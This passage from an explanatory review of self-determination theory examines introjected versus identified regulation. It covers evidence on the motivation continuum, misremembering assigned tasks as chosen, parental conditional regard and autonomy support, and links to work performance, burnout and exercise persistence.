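Chemolli and Gagné also found a weakness in Ryan and Connell's original evidence. Ryan and Connell had scored each pair of categories of reasons for schoolwork by how close the two are in the theory's order, and reported that this score explained more than 60% of the variation in the squared correlations between categories. Chemolli and Gagné tried the same calculation on several sets of correlations, some of which clearly fitted the predicted order worse than others. The result supported a continuum every time, so passing this test is weak evidence for one.

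Rasch analysis may be too strict, however. Howard and colleagues object that it forces the answers onto one dimension and so fails whenever a second one plays any part. Rasch analysis also assumes that agreement with an item can only rise along the continuum. If introjection belongs in the middle, agreement with "I'd be ashamed" should rise and then fall, because people at one end only fear punishment and people at the other enjoy the work. The model would fit such answers badly even if the continuum were real.

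The main evidence in favour is the meta-analysis by Howard and colleagues. They gathered 486 samples, with more than 205,000 participants, from studies that had used any of 13 established questionnaires. They used multidimensional scaling, which turns correlations into distances, so that strongly correlated types of motivation are close together. A single line reproduced the distances almost perfectly, with the types in the predicted order: amotivation, external regulation, introjected regulation, identified regulation and intrinsic motivation. According to Howard and colleagues, Sheldon and colleagues (2017) got nearly identical results with a new questionnaire. Sheldon and colleagues also found signs of a second, much weaker dimension, which they thought might be the effort or self-control that each type demands.

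This is strong evidence about the order of the types in work, sport, exercise and education. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because the analysis used correlations averaged over many samples. The distances between types varied a great deal from sample to sample, and differences in questionnaire or in participants' country, age or gender did not explain this. Howard and colleagues describe multidimensional scaling as exploratory. They also found integrated regulation practically indistinguishable from identified regulation, so questionnaires seem unable to measure the further step from accepting a value to reconciling it with one's other values.

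Introjection was about equally far from external and identified regulation on the continuum. Its average correlation was .60 with identified regulation and .31 with intrinsic motivation. Howard and colleagues question the usual practice of averaging introjection with external regulation into a "controlled motivation" score, because doing so discards what introjection shares with the autonomous types.

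The two sides also disagree about what an ordered pattern of correlations, or simplex, means. Ryan and Connell took Guttman's simplex to describe things that differ both in kind and in degree, whereas Howard and colleagues write that a simplex rules out differences in kind. On Ryan and Connell's reading, shame and belief can be different sorts of motive that happen to involve different amounts of autonomy, while on Howard and colleagues' reading, identified regulation is only more of something that introjection already contains. The correlations would have the same order in either case, so their order can't show which reading is right.

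Bifactor models come closer to telling the two apart. They split each answer into a part that all the items share and a part that belongs to one type of motivation, as a teacher might explain an algebra mark by general ability in mathematics plus a knack for algebra. Howard, Gagné and colleagues (2016), in *Using Bifactor Exploratory Structural Equation Modeling to Test for a Continuum Structure*, fitted such a model to the answers of 1,124 Canadian workers. They found a general factor that looked like degree of autonomy, but the separate types also helped to predict other things about the workers. Litalien, Morin and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of a continuum structure of academic self-determination*, used the same approach with 547 undergraduates and 571 graduate students and again reported support for a continuum.

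In the study of Canadian workers, those who agreed more with introjected reasons tended to score higher on the general factor, while agreement with external reasons had little relation to it. This conflicts with the Relative Autonomy Index, which subtracts the score for introjected reasons once and the score for external reasons twice. For this reason, the researchers who found a continuum also advised against using the index.

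The most reasonable conclusion is that people's answers reflect a shared dimension of autonomy, but that introjected and identified regulation also have features of their own. Profile studies, which group people by their whole pattern of scores, fit this view. Howard and colleagues cite work showing that employees typically act for several kinds of reasons at once.

### Whether people know their own reasons

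Questionnaires record the reasons people give, and Ryan and Connell did not claim that these are the real causes of behaviour. They added that introjection is especially open to distorted reporting, and that clinical methods or close study of a person's language may often reveal it better than a questionnaire.

False self-ascription, in which a person mistakes someone else's goal for her own, can distort questionnaire results. *Self-Infiltration vs. Self-Compatibility Checking in Dealing with Unattractive Tasks* (Kazén, Baumann and Kuhl, 2003) calls this "misinformed" introjection and distinguishes it from "informed" introjection, in which she knows where the goal came from. A misinformed person might sincerely rate "I think it's important" as very true, and the questionnaire would then record her introjected motive as identified.

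In 1994, Kuhl and Kazén devised a way to study such mistakes. Their participants played a secretary on a simulated working day, with a list of 27 small tasks such as sharpening pencils and sorting letters. Each participant chose nine tasks to do later. The experimenter, who played the boss, assigned another nine, and nobody picked the last nine. Participants later took a surprise memory test, in which they had to say where each task had come from. Some claimed assigned tasks as their own choices more often than they claimed unpicked ones. Kuhl and Kazén took this as a sign of introjection.

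The people who did so were "state-oriented", meaning they have trouble shaking off bad feelings. State-oriented people typically say they feel paralysed when they hear that their work was completely unsatisfactory, while "action-oriented" people say they don't let it bother them for long.

Kazén and colleagues later acknowledged that the 1994 results were ambiguous, because participants may have liked some of the boss's tasks and adopted them willingly. In *Self-Infiltration*, Baumann and Kuhl (2003) therefore asked people to rate how attractive each task was and focused on the unattractive ones. They thought that lasting sadness makes it harder for people to consult their own preferences, so they predicted that state-oriented people would make the mistake when sad.

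In Baumann and Kuhl's first study, 63 students rated 48 office tasks and then chose half of them. A boss also assigned half, so each task was chosen, assigned, both or neither. The researchers divided the students by how sad they said they felt, though even the sadder group was only mildly sad. In the second study, 32 people watched either a report about a Romanian orphanage or Mr. Bean comedy sketches before taking the memory test. The table shows how often each group wrongly remembered an unattractive task as one they had chosen.

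| Group | Tasks only the boss had chosen | Tasks nobody had chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, state-oriented, sadder | 19.2% | 9.0% |
| Study 1, state-oriented, less sad | 8.4% | 16.7% |
| Study 1, action-oriented, sadder | 11.9% | 17.7% |
| Study 1, action-oriented, less sad | 21.2% | 15.7% |
| Study 2, state-oriented, sad film | 28.1% | 14.6% |
| Study 2, state-oriented, funny film | 22.9% | 30.2% |
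| Study 2, action-oriented, sad film | 13.5% | 18.8% |
| Study 2, action-oriented, funny film | 21.9% | 22.9% |

As predicted, sad state-oriented people were the only group in either study who claimed the boss's tasks as their own choices significantly more often than they claimed tasks nobody had chosen. They were no more likely than others to make the opposite mistake of crediting the boss with their own choices, so their memory was not worse in general. In the first study, state-oriented people also reported more stray thoughts about the boss's unattractive tasks than about the unchosen ones while reading a text about yoga. Baumann and Kuhl took this as a sign of inner conflict, which fits introjection better than identification.

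The effect is small, though. In the first study, it comes from 13 people and six tasks of each kind, so the difference between 19.2% and 9.0% is roughly half a task per person. The second study has only eight people in the critical group. In that study, the sad film raised state-oriented people's false claims to the boss's tasks by about five percentage points compared with the funny film, but it lowered their false claims to unchosen tasks by almost sixteen. Most of the contrast therefore comes from sad people making fewer mistakes about tasks that nobody had given them, which makes the result less striking. Baumann and Kuhl would answer that the unchosen tasks show how readily a person says "mine" when unsure, and that the boss's tasks should be judged against that baseline.

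Kazén and colleagues report three more experiments with consistent results. In the first, 60 students judged activities for a children's training programme that the researchers had made to seem pointless. The second put participants under external pressure, and the third examined sad mood again. All of these experiments come from the same group at the University of Osnabrück, so replications by other laboratories would be valuable.

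The experiments also didn't directly measure introjection as self-determination theory defines it. Baumann and Kuhl assume that people can't easily identify with an unattractive task when nobody gives them a reason for it. But the theory says identified regulation can carry people through dull work, and a participant might supply her own reason, such as wanting a tidy office. Nobody checked whether participants would have felt guilty about leaving the pencils blunt. The experiments do show that people can mistake an assignment for a choice, which casts doubt on even the most sincere questionnaire answer. They don't show how often this happens with things that matter, such as a career or a religion, where people have had years to forget whether the idea was originally theirs.

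Research on automatic behaviour raises the same doubt. In four studies reported in *Inaccurate self-knowledge formation as a result of automatic behavior*, Bar-Anan, Wilson and Hassin (2010) primed people with a goal, using cues to activate it without people noticing its influence. The goal affected what people did, but they attributed their behaviour to some other inner state. Other researchers have since failed to reproduce many priming effects, so these studies are weaker evidence than they seemed in 2010.

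There is some reason to think that mistakes of this kind are more common among some respondents than others, which makes them matter more. Ryan and Connell cite a 1987 study by Connell and Ilardi, which found that, of the types of reason, introjection best predicted whether children would overrate their ability at school. A child who needs to think well of herself may also prefer to believe that she works because she values learning. If so, some introjected children will be classified as identified, and studies that compare the two groups will tend to underestimate the difference between them.

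## How upbringing and instruction produce one or the other

Self-determination theory attributes much of the difference between introjected and identified regulation to how parents, teachers and others pass on a rule. It predicts that conditional regard, giving a person more affection or esteem for behaving as wished or less for not doing so, produces introjection, while autonomy support produces identification. Psychologists have found correlations that fit both predictions, but the main experiment tested autonomy support.

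### How a parent's esteem becomes self-esteem

Suppose a boy's father is warm after a good school report and distant after a bad one. On the theory's account, the boy comes to study from introjected motives in several steps:

1. He learns which marks bring warmth and which bring distance.
2. He begins to expect the distance before it comes, so a bad mark worries him on the way home.
3. The worry also arises when his father is away, and studying relieves it.
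4. He starts to treat himself as his father treats him, thinking well of himself after a good mark and badly after a poor one.
5. He studies to keep his own good opinion, and would do so even if his father never saw another report.

The psychologist Justin Aronfreed described the anxiety in steps 2 and 3 in 1968, without suggesting that it harmed children. Assor, Roth and Deci (2004), in *The Emotional Costs of Parents’ Conditional Regard*, add the fourth step, arguing that a child whose parents esteem him only on certain conditions readily comes to esteem himself only on the same conditions. He would then probably feel driven to study, feel satisfied only briefly when he succeeds, because there is always another test, and feel ashamed when he fails.

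Assor and colleagues mention two older ideas that could explain why a child would take over a penalty and impose it on himself. George Herbert Mead held that people form their view of themselves from how others treat them. Mark Leary and Roy Baumeister proposed that self-esteem works as a gauge of social acceptance. If they are right, the child's drop in self-esteem could be useful as a sign that he may be about to lose someone's regard. The mechanism could therefore work as described without being harmful overall.

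Self-determination theory predicts that conditional regard is harmful because it puts two of the child's needs in conflict. Haines and Schutte (2022) explain in *Parental conditional regard* that the child has to give up some autonomy to stay close to his parents, or some closeness to keep his autonomy.

Autonomy support gives the child a reason he can judge for himself. A father who wants his son to revise fractions could explain that next year's science depends on them, agree that they are tedious, and let him decide when to do them. The explanation lets the boy ask himself whether he cares about the science. His father's agreement lets him find fractions boring without feeling disloyal, and having some choice lets him regard the revision as his own decision. He may also decide that the reason is a poor one, and his father has to accept that risk.

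In *Autonomy and Autonomy Disturbances in Self-Development and Psychopathology*, Ryan, Deci and Vansteenkiste hold that autonomy requires considering possibilities openly. A boy who expects to lose his father's affection if he doesn't become a scientist has a motive not to consider some possibilities, such as that he doesn't want to be one.

### An experiment with a dull task

*Facilitating Internalization* (Deci, Eghrari and colleagues, 1994) reports an experiment on the effects of autonomy support. The researchers chose a dull task, because people don't need to internalize a reason for doing something they already enjoy. Participants pressed a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a computer screen.

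The researchers varied three features of the instructions: whether the experimenter gave a meaningful reason for the task, whether the experimenter acknowledged that participants might find it boring, and whether the wording conveyed choice or put pressure on them. A free-choice period followed.

Deci and colleagues found that a reason, acknowledgement and choice all promoted internalization, measured by whether people continued the task of their own accord. *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* reports that when the instructions had at least two of these features, participants who spent longer on the task also tended to say they valued it and had felt free while doing it. When the instructions had one feature or none, people did less of the task, and those who did more of it tended to value it less and feel less free.

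In a hypothetical example, Maya and Tom are given a reason for doing a dot task, some sympathy and an offer of choice, while Lena and Omar are told only that they must do it. Maya carries on with the dots and says the task was worthwhile, while Tom reads a magazine and says it was pointless. Lena carries on but says she felt pushed, and Omar reads a magazine but says he felt free. Behaviour matches stated feelings for Maya and Tom but not for Lena and Omar.

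Deci and colleagues take agreement as a sign of integration and disagreement as a sign of introjection. On their reading, Lena keeps pressing the key because she has taken in the instruction without accepting it. This is a natural interpretation, but Lena may instead have suspected that the experimenter would check how much she had done, in which case her motivation was external. The experiment is therefore better evidence that her motivation was controlled than that it was introjected.

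Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance could also explain Maya's case. It holds that people who have done something dull for little reward may persuade themselves that it was worthwhile. Later experiments found this mainly among people who felt they had chosen to do it. If Maya rated the task after the free-choice period, she may have valued it because she had carried on, rather than carried on because she valued it. Dissonance theory would then predict agreement between ratings and behaviour under the same instructions as self-determination theory does.

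"Integration" is also a strong word for what happened. Maya may have accepted the task's purpose, which would be identified regulation, but a single session of the dot task can hardly show that she had reconciled this purpose with her other values. She might just have come to enjoy the task.

The main result still holds. The researchers decided who received which instructions, so participants' temperament and upbringing are unlikely to explain why some groups did more of the task than others. Giving reasons, acknowledging feelings and offering choice changed what people did, at least for a few minutes on a task that hardly mattered to them.

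### Conditional regard across generations and areas of life

Assor and colleagues first studied 124 women and their daughters, who were university students. The mothers reported how far their own parents' affection had depended on their doing well at school. They also answered questions about their self-esteem, how they coped with stress and how they thought people should raise children. The daughters reported how far their mothers' affection depended on the daughters' doing well at school.

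Mothers who remembered more conditional regard from their own parents had lower self-esteem, with correlations of −.19 for the grandmother's regard and −.31 for the grandfather's. They were also less in favour of supporting children's autonomy (−.24 and −.26), and their daughters were more likely to describe them as conditional too (.21 and .36). Assor and colleagues suggest that the women had introjected the practice and so used it rigidly, even though it had hurt them. That may be true, but the researchers didn't ask whether the women felt compelled to treat their daughters this way.

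In a second study, Assor and colleagues asked 110 students about four areas: hiding anger, fear and sadness; being helpful and considerate; schoolwork; and sport. For each area, students reported how conditional their parents' affection had been, whether they felt an inner compulsion to behave as their parents wanted, whether they felt they had a choice, and how often they had behaved that way in the past year. The researchers treated compulsion as the sign of introjection and choice as the sign of identified or integrated regulation. The table shows how each correlated with conditional regard.

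| Area | Parent | Inner compulsion | Sense of choice | Frequency of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding emotions | Mother | .51 | −.25 | .20 |
| Hiding emotions | Father | .32 | −.29 | .32 |
| Helping | Mother | .53 | .00 | .16 |
| Helping | Father | .38 | −.07 | .15 |
| Schoolwork | Mother | .15 | −.26 | −.06 |
| Schoolwork | Father | .35 | −.03 | .05 |
| Sport | Mother | .20 | −.05 | .19 |
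| Sport | Father | .21 | .06 | .21 |

Students whose parents' regard had been more conditional felt more compelled to do what their parents wanted in every area, and did slightly more of it in every area except schoolwork. This fits the theory's prediction that conditional regard works by making people feel they have to comply. It also appeared to have harmful effects. For example, students whose mothers' regard had been conditional on schoolwork resented their mothers more (.51) and reported larger swings in self-esteem (.38).

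Assor and colleagues found that compulsion accounted for the link between conditional regard and behaviour in five of six analyses. For example, the link between mothers' conditional regard and hiding emotions fell from .22 to −.15, which is not reliably different from zero, once the model included compulsion. But these analyses can't show that conditional regard came first, then compulsion, then the behaviour. The results would be the same if students who already felt driven remembered their mothers as more demanding.

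Assor and colleagues offer only partly convincing evidence against the idea that introjection is just a stage, and that a child who practises the piano under pressure will later come to value it. They point out that their participants still felt compelled as adults, and that conditional regard was associated with, if anything, less sense of choice. However, only three of the eight correlations with choice were clearly negative, and the other five were close to zero. The researchers also did not follow the same children over time to see whether they came to value what they had felt compelled to do.

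### Extra affection and withdrawn affection

Many parents who would never withdraw affection over a bad mark readily show extra affection after a good one. Roth, Assor and colleagues (2009) therefore measured the two practices separately in *The Emotional and Academic Consequences of Parental Conditional Regard*. They expected withdrawn affection to make teenagers resentful and less willing to try. Because extra affection feels partly supportive, they expected it to lead teenagers to take in their parents' demands, but only as introjects.

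Researchers surveyed 169 ninth-graders at two Israeli schools about their parents and themselves, and asked teachers about the pupils' schoolwork. Pupils who reported that their parents showed extra affection when they studied felt more compelled to study (.25 for mothers and .27 for fathers). Teachers were also somewhat more likely to describe these pupils as focused on grades (.16 and .20), for instance as arguing for better marks without trying to learn from their mistakes. When pupils reported that their parents withdrew affection if they didn't study, teachers were more likely to say they put little effort into their schoolwork (.17 and .16).

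The two practices were harder to separate than this suggests. Mothers who gave extra affection for studying often also withdrew it for doing badly (a correlation of .53). Extra affection correlated almost as strongly with resentment of the mother (.30) as withdrawn affection did (.33). Only nine of Roth and colleagues' 24 comparisons between the correlations for the two practices showed a reliable difference. The expected pattern is clearer in their statistical models, which include both practices at once. Few pupils reported much withdrawn affection over schoolwork, which averaged 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 6, so the study provides little evidence about parents who use it often.

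Surprisingly, pupils who felt compelled to hide their fear were also more likely to say that it got out of control (.46), for example by stopping them from concentrating on anything else. A mother who is especially loving when her daughter hides fear may therefore end up with a daughter who feels she must be calm but finds it harder to stay calm.

In a second sample of 156 ninth-graders, Roth and colleagues compared extra affection with autonomy support. They measured two forms of support for schoolwork. One was seeing the child's point of view and giving reasons, and the other was showing by example that learning is worthwhile. Pupils rated how much compulsion and choice they felt, and teachers rated how the pupils worked. The table gives the correlations for mothers.

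| What the mother does | Inner compulsion | Sense of choice | Focus on grades | Interest in learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives extra affection for studying | .26 | −.09 | .18 | −.14 |
| Sees the child's view and gives reasons | .06 | .16 | .03 | .17 |
| Shows that she enjoys learning | .00 | .20 | −.01 | .19 |

The pattern for fathers was similar. Extra affection goes with compulsion and a focus on grades, and both forms of support go with choice and interest. But these associations are small. A correlation of .19 means that a mother's enjoyment of learning accounts for less than 4% of the variation in teachers' ratings of pupils' interest.

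Haines and Schutte's meta-analysis covered 31 samples of children, adolescents and young adults. Parental conditional regard correlated .33 with introjected regulation, .29 with self-esteem that depends on meeting standards, .22 with depressive symptoms and −.24 with closeness in relationships. Extra affection was more strongly linked to introjection than withdrawn affection was, but less strongly linked to depressive symptoms. Both differences fit Roth and colleagues' predictions.

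The correlation with introjection depends heavily on one way of measuring introjection, because most of the studies used Assor and colleagues' compulsion questions or a version of them. One of these questions is whether the need to study hard leads a person to give up things they really want to do. A student who studies from pride and doesn't feel she is missing anything might score low, even if her self-worth depends entirely on her marks.

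### Whether conditional regard is the cause

These correlations would also arise if unhappy people remembered their parents as colder than they were. Assor and colleagues asked adults about their childhoods, so their results are open to this objection. Roth and colleagues asked teenagers about their current lives and had teachers rate their schoolwork. A pupil's gloomy mood can't easily explain her teacher's ratings, although the correlations with those ratings are among the smallest in the study.

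Researchers define conditional regard by what the child perceives. A father may love his son unconditionally but fail to show it. This definition suits the theory, since a child can only respond to the affection he notices. But it means that a study can find a link between perceived conditional regard and introjection even if the father's actual behaviour makes little difference.

Shared genes are another possible explanation. An anxious, perfectionist parent may be more likely to make affection depend on marks, and may also pass on a tendency to feel driven. The three-generation study doesn't rule this out, because genes could make a woman resemble her mother in how she treats her own daughter. Twin or adoption studies would be a better test, as would studies of teachers, who are seldom related to their pupils. One such study, *Longitudinal Relations between Teachers' Regards and Students'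 Autonomous Motivation among Chinese Pupils* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2026), examines teachers' conditional and unconditional regard over time and considers whether frustrated autonomy connects it with pupils' motivation.

Parents also respond to their children, so a child's motivation may come before the parents' behavior. A girl who already cries over every lost mark may get more hugs when she does well because her parents are relieved. A boy who has stopped working may get less warmth because the family argues about it every evening.

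Ryan and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Bernier, Carlson and Whipple, who observed how mothers treated children aged 12 to 15 months. Children whose mothers gave more autonomy support had better impulse control and planning at 18 and 26 months, even after the researchers allowed for the children's cognitive ability and the mothers' education. Reverse causation is less likely because the mothers' behaviour was observed before the outcomes were measured. But shared genes could still contribute, and impulse control and planning in a toddler are not yet identified regulation.

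Researchers have also made acceptance conditional in experiments. Assor and colleagues cite Jeff Schimel and others, who found in 2001 that people became more defensive when others liked them for their achievements than when others liked them for who they were. Mark Baldwin found that bringing conditional acceptance to mind could make people judge themselves more harshly. Neither genes nor reverse causation would explain these results. However, the results concern short-term reactions, and a brief reaction doesn't necessarily mean that a person has taken in a rule.

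Conditional regard therefore probably contributes to introjection, but the correlation of .33 is a poor measure of how much, because some of it may come from memory, genes or children's effects on their parents. The causal evidence for autonomy support is stronger because it includes the experiment with the dots, although a few sentences from an experimenter may not work in the same way as years of living with a parent.

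### Whether praise is the trouble

Nearly all praise is conditional in the trivial sense that it follows something a person has done. If that were enough to produce introjection, parents and teachers could hardly encourage anyone without causing it.

*The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (Deci and Ryan, 1987) argues that the same kind of event can support autonomy or control behaviour, depending on whether it promotes choice or pressures a person towards a particular outcome. A teacher who tells a pupil that her second paragraph makes the argument much clearer gives her useful information about her writing. If he says it to make her write the next essay his way, she may well feel pressured. *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning* (Deci, Ryan and Williams, 1996) includes informative feedback among the conditions that help people internalize the reasons for an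 activity.

According to Roth and colleagues, praise can do harm when it implies that the speaker is evaluating the person, or when it makes the person's worth depend on the result. Melissa Kamins and Carol Dweck studied the second kind in 1999 by comparing praise for the child with praise for how the child did something. Calling a girl clever because she solved a problem suggests that she would be less clever if she had failed, while praising the way she checked her working gives her a method to use next time.

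This is compatible with Schimel's finding that people are less defensive when others like them for who they are, because they can expect to still be liked after a failure. A girl who hears that she is clever whenever she succeeds has reason to worry about the next problem, unlike a girl whose parents like her company whether or not she can do algebra.

A long dispute about rewards does little to answer this question. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, defend the finding that rewards can undermine intrinsic motivation against Cameron and Pierce, whose 1994 meta-analysis had found only a minimal effect. Both sides were asking whether rewards make people lose interest in things they already enjoyed, so resolving the dispute wouldn't show whether praising a child for a dull chore leads the child to introject it.

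The studies of conditional regard don't isolate harmful praise very well either. Roth and colleagues, for example, ask pupils whether their mothers appreciate them much more than usual when they study hard. One girl might agree because her mother's love depends on her marks, and another because her mother is always loving and is also pleased to see her working. Both would get the same score, but the theory predicts introjection only for the first.

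Assor and colleagues advise parents to direct their disappointment at what the child did and to keep showing the child love. They also suggest finding out why the child didn't do what the parents hoped, since the child may not have understood the reason for it. The father in the earlier example could tell his son that he is disappointed with the report, ask what went wrong with the fractions, and be as warm that evening as he would have been after a good report.

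## Effects on persistence, performance and wellbeing

People who do something because they think it is important (identified regulation) tend to feel better than people who do it to feel worthy or avoid guilt (introjected regulation). They also tend to perform somewhat better and persist longer, but these differences are less certain. Introjected regulation is often associated with good performance too, even though self-determination theory groups it with fear of punishment.

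### Results from workplaces and schools

The most detailed figures come from research on work. *Beyond Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Van den Broeck, Howard and colleagues, 2021) combined 124 samples of working adults and analysed each type of motivation separately. The table shows how strongly each type correlated with what employees did and how they felt, after correction for measurement error.

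| Outcome | External | Introjected | Identified | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | .04 | .28 | .43 | .36 |
| Taking initiative | .20 | .27 | .38 | .47 |
| Helping beyond the job description | −.07 | .29 | .34 | .31 |
| Engagement | .01 | .18 | .57 | .67 |
| Job satisfaction | .03 | .17 | .47 | .57 |
| Intention to quit | −.08 | −.10 | −.29 | −.32 |
| Distress | .09 | .06 | −.23 | −.24 |
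| Burnout | .08 | .08 | −.25 | −.40 |

The table has no separate row for effort. The closest measure is engagement, which psychologists usually define as energy, dedication and absorption in the work. Intention to quit is an indirect measure of persistence, since many people who intend to quit never do.

Identified regulation has the better result in every row of the table. It also predicts performance better than intrinsic motivation does, perhaps because every job has dull parts, and people who care about the job's purpose will do those too. Van den Broeck and colleagues call introjected regulation Janus-faced because it is associated with better performance and more engagement, but also with slightly more distress and burnout.

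Introjection is associated with better work outcomes than self-determination theory suggests. In *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, Hagger and Star (2026) expected both introjection and external regulation to correlate with lower engagement, wellbeing, performance and job satisfaction, and they concluded that the overall pattern of correlations across 192 studies fitted the theory. But Van den Broeck and colleagues found that introjection correlates positively with engagement, satisfaction and performance, while external regulation has close to zero correlation with all three. They therefore advise against averaging the two into a "controlled motivation" score.

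Most studies of this kind test whether each correlation differs from zero, which doesn't show whether introjection and identification differ from each other. Van den Broeck and colleagues checked whether the confidence intervals for the two correlations overlapped. The intervals did not overlap for seven of 13 outcomes, including performance, intention to quit, distress and burnout, but they did for the other six, including initiative, helping and absenteeism. This is a rough test, because many of the same employees contributed to both correlations.

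Results from education are similar. Researchers who combined 344 samples of students, totalling 223,209 participants, found that identified regulation had an especially strong link with persistence. Introjected regulation was linked to persistence too, but also to wanting to outperform others and to signs of poor wellbeing.

### Comparing people who identify equally

Introjection may look better in these figures than it should, because people who introject a task often identify with it as well. In Van den Broeck and colleagues' data, the two correlate at .54. Suppose a nurse would be ashamed to do her job badly and also believes in it. Her belief may be the reason she works well, but her good work will still count in favour of introjection.

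The published correlations allow a rough calculation of what would be left if everyone identified with their work to the same degree. When two predictors overlap, the standard formula for the separate contribution of introjection is:

(correlation of introjection with the outcome − overlap × correlation of identification with the outcome) ÷ (1 − overlap²)

For performance, this gives (.28 − .54 × .43) ÷ (1 − .54²) = .07. For burnout, it gives (.08 + .54 × .25) ÷ (1 − .54²) = .30. The next table applies the formula to both types of regulation.

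| Outcome | Introjected: correlation | Introjected: separate contribution | Identified: correlation | Identified: separate contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | .28 | .07 | .43 | .39 |
| Engagement | .18 | −.18 | .57 | .67 |
| Job satisfaction | .17 | −.12 | .47 | .53 |
| Intention to quit | −.10 | .08 | −.29 | −.33 |
| Distress | .06 | .26 | −.23 | −.37 |
| Burnout | .08 | .30 | −.25 | −.41 |

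By this calculation, introjection has almost no benefits. If two nurses believe in their work equally, the one who also motivates herself with shame should perform about as well as the other, enjoy the job less and be more likely to burn out.

One reason to be careful with this result is technical. The correlations come from partly different sets of samples, and Van den Broeck and colleagues warn that regression becomes unreliable when all the types of motivation are included, because they overlap so much. They prefer relative weights analysis, which divides the overlap among the predictors. By this method, introjection contributes something useful. It accounts for 17% of the variation in performance that motivation explains, compared with 35% for identification. For helping beyond the job description, introjection accounts for 34% and identification for 31%.

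The other reason is that one motive may develop into the other. Perhaps the nurse took her job seriously at first only because she was afraid of feeling useless, and came to believe in it later. Her shame would then have led to her belief, which led to her good work. The calculation attributes the work entirely to the belief, because it compares people at one moment and doesn't account for how their motives developed. The effects of introjection therefore depend partly on how often it turns into identification, which these data can't establish.

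### Where the pattern changes

Identified regulation correlates more strongly with performance than introjected regulation does, but the gap is much smaller in unpublished studies. In published studies, performance correlated .18 with introjection and .41 with identification. In unpublished ones, the correlations were .38 and .43. The gap for distress shrinks less. Distress correlated .01 with introjection and −.32 with identification in published studies, and .15 and −.10 in unpublished ones.

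Researchers may be more likely to submit results that fit the theory, and journals may be more likely to accept them. Van den Broeck and colleagues tested statistically for this bias and found little sign of it overall. Only nine unpublished samples measured performance alongside introjected or identified regulation. Still, the claim that employees with identified regulation feel better than those with introjected regulation is better supported than the claim that they work better.

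Culture may matter too. Introjection correlated with slightly more burnout in 51 samples from Western countries (.12) and slightly less in five samples from Eastern countries (−.12). Its correlation with job satisfaction was .11 in the West and .60 in the East. These results fit Miller's argument about duty, but the Eastern figure for job satisfaction comes from only two samples, which is far too few to confirm it.

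Introjection also had a stronger link with performance among manual workers (.45, from four samples) than among office workers (.17, from nine). This may be because pressuring oneself helps more with tasks that mainly demand persistence than with tasks that require fresh ideas. Van den Broeck and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they call for research that separates the quantity of work from its quality.

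### What could produce these correlations

Van den Broeck and colleagues left out experiments and interventions, and most of the studies they included asked employees about motivation and outcomes at the same time. The correlations may therefore reflect the effect of motivation on performance or the effect of performance on motivation. For example, a salesman may decide that selling is important after a good year, or start to feel guilty about it after a bad one.

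Mood could also affect all the answers at once. Someone who fills in a questionnaire in a low mood may report that her job is pointless, that she feels bad about herself and that she is exhausted. This would make identification look protective and introjection look harmful, even if neither had any effect.

Some of the link between introjection and poor wellbeing could also come from overlap between the questions used to measure them. Researchers measure introjection by asking people whether they would feel guilty, ashamed or worthless. Guilt and feelings of worthlessness are also symptoms of depression, so a depressed person may score high on introjection for almost any activity.

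Following people over time helps with the problem of reverse causation, since a swimmer's decision to quit next year can't have caused her reasons for swimming now. It doesn't rule out other causes that affect both her reasons and her decision.

### Staying with an activity

In the best-known study of this kind, *Associations Among Perceived Autonomy Support, Forms of Self-Regulation, and Persistence*, Pelletier, Fortier and colleagues (2001) asked 369 competitive swimmers why they swam and checked who was still swimming 10 and 22 months later. Swimmers with more identified or intrinsic reasons were more likely to have stayed at both points. Those with more introjected reasons were more likely to have stayed at 10 months, but introjection no longer predicted persistence at 22 months. External regulation did not clearly predict persistence at 10 months but was associated with dropping out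 by 22 months.

The theory would predict this. A girl who trains because she would feel like a quitter if she stopped has a strong reason to turn up next week, but that reason may weaken over two years as she finds other ways to feel good about herself or gets used to the idea of stopping. A girl who values what swimming does for her keeps her reason as time passes.

However, the change from a significant to a non-significant result is weak evidence that the effect faded. The later estimate may have been only slightly smaller, or less precise. The swimmers' reasons may also have changed. Some who began with introjected reasons could have come to value the sport, in which case their first-season questionnaire answers would no longer have been accurate.

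In *Exercise, physical activity, and self-determination theory*, Teixeira, Carraça and colleagues (2012) reviewed 66 studies of adults who were not competitive athletes. They found consistent links between autonomous motivation and exercise, but mixed results for introjection. Identified regulation (valuing the benefits of exercise) tended to predict taking up exercise better than intrinsic motivation (enjoying it) did, while intrinsic motivation better predicted long-term exercise.

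Results for introjection varied, as two studies in the review show. Among 375 British exercisers, those with more introjected reasons for exercising were further along in making it a habit but did not have fewer relapses. Those with more identified reasons were further along and had fewer relapses. Among 276 Canadian undergraduates, introjection was associated with more exercise in women and less in men after the researchers controlled for the other types of motivation.

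Of the 66 studies in the review, 42 were purely cross-sectional. In a more recent study, *Exercise unveiled*, Aydin (2026) surveyed 283 students in Istanbul in 2021, when Turkey had curfews and weekend quarantines. She had predicted that intrinsic, identified and introjected regulation would all be associated with more exercise, but reports positive links for only the intrinsic and introjected types. With gyms and teams disrupted, guilt may have partly replaced routine in getting students to exercise. But the students reported their own exercise, and those who felt guilty about not exercising also had a reason to exaggerate.

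### Parents with activity monitors

In *Longitudinal associations between parents' motivations to exercise and their moderate-to-vigorous physical activity*, Emm-Collison, Jago and colleagues (2019) avoided that problem by asking parents to wear accelerometers, which record movement. The parents had children at primary schools in England, and the researchers took measurements when the children were aged 5–6, 8–9 and 10–11. Parents rated their reasons for exercising from 0 to 4.

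At the second measurement, parents did about 50 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day. Those who scored one point higher on identified regulation did 5.4 minutes more at the second measurement and 4.9 minutes more at the third. Introjection had no clear link with activity at the second measurement, but at the third, parents who scored one point higher on it did 3.2 minutes less.

Emm-Collison and colleagues also found that each extra point of introjection went with a decline of 0.52 minutes per year in parents' daily activity. They concluded that exercise programmes should avoid making parents feel guilty. The study gives little support for this advice, though it may be good. The decline is only about 1% of the parents' daily activity, and the estimated decline for identified regulation was slightly larger, at 0.55 minutes per year. Only the estimate for introjection was reliably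 different from zero (between −0.88 and −0.16), as the one for identification was less precise (between −1.18 and 0.07). But the two estimates are similar, so there is no evidence that activity declined faster with one than with the other.

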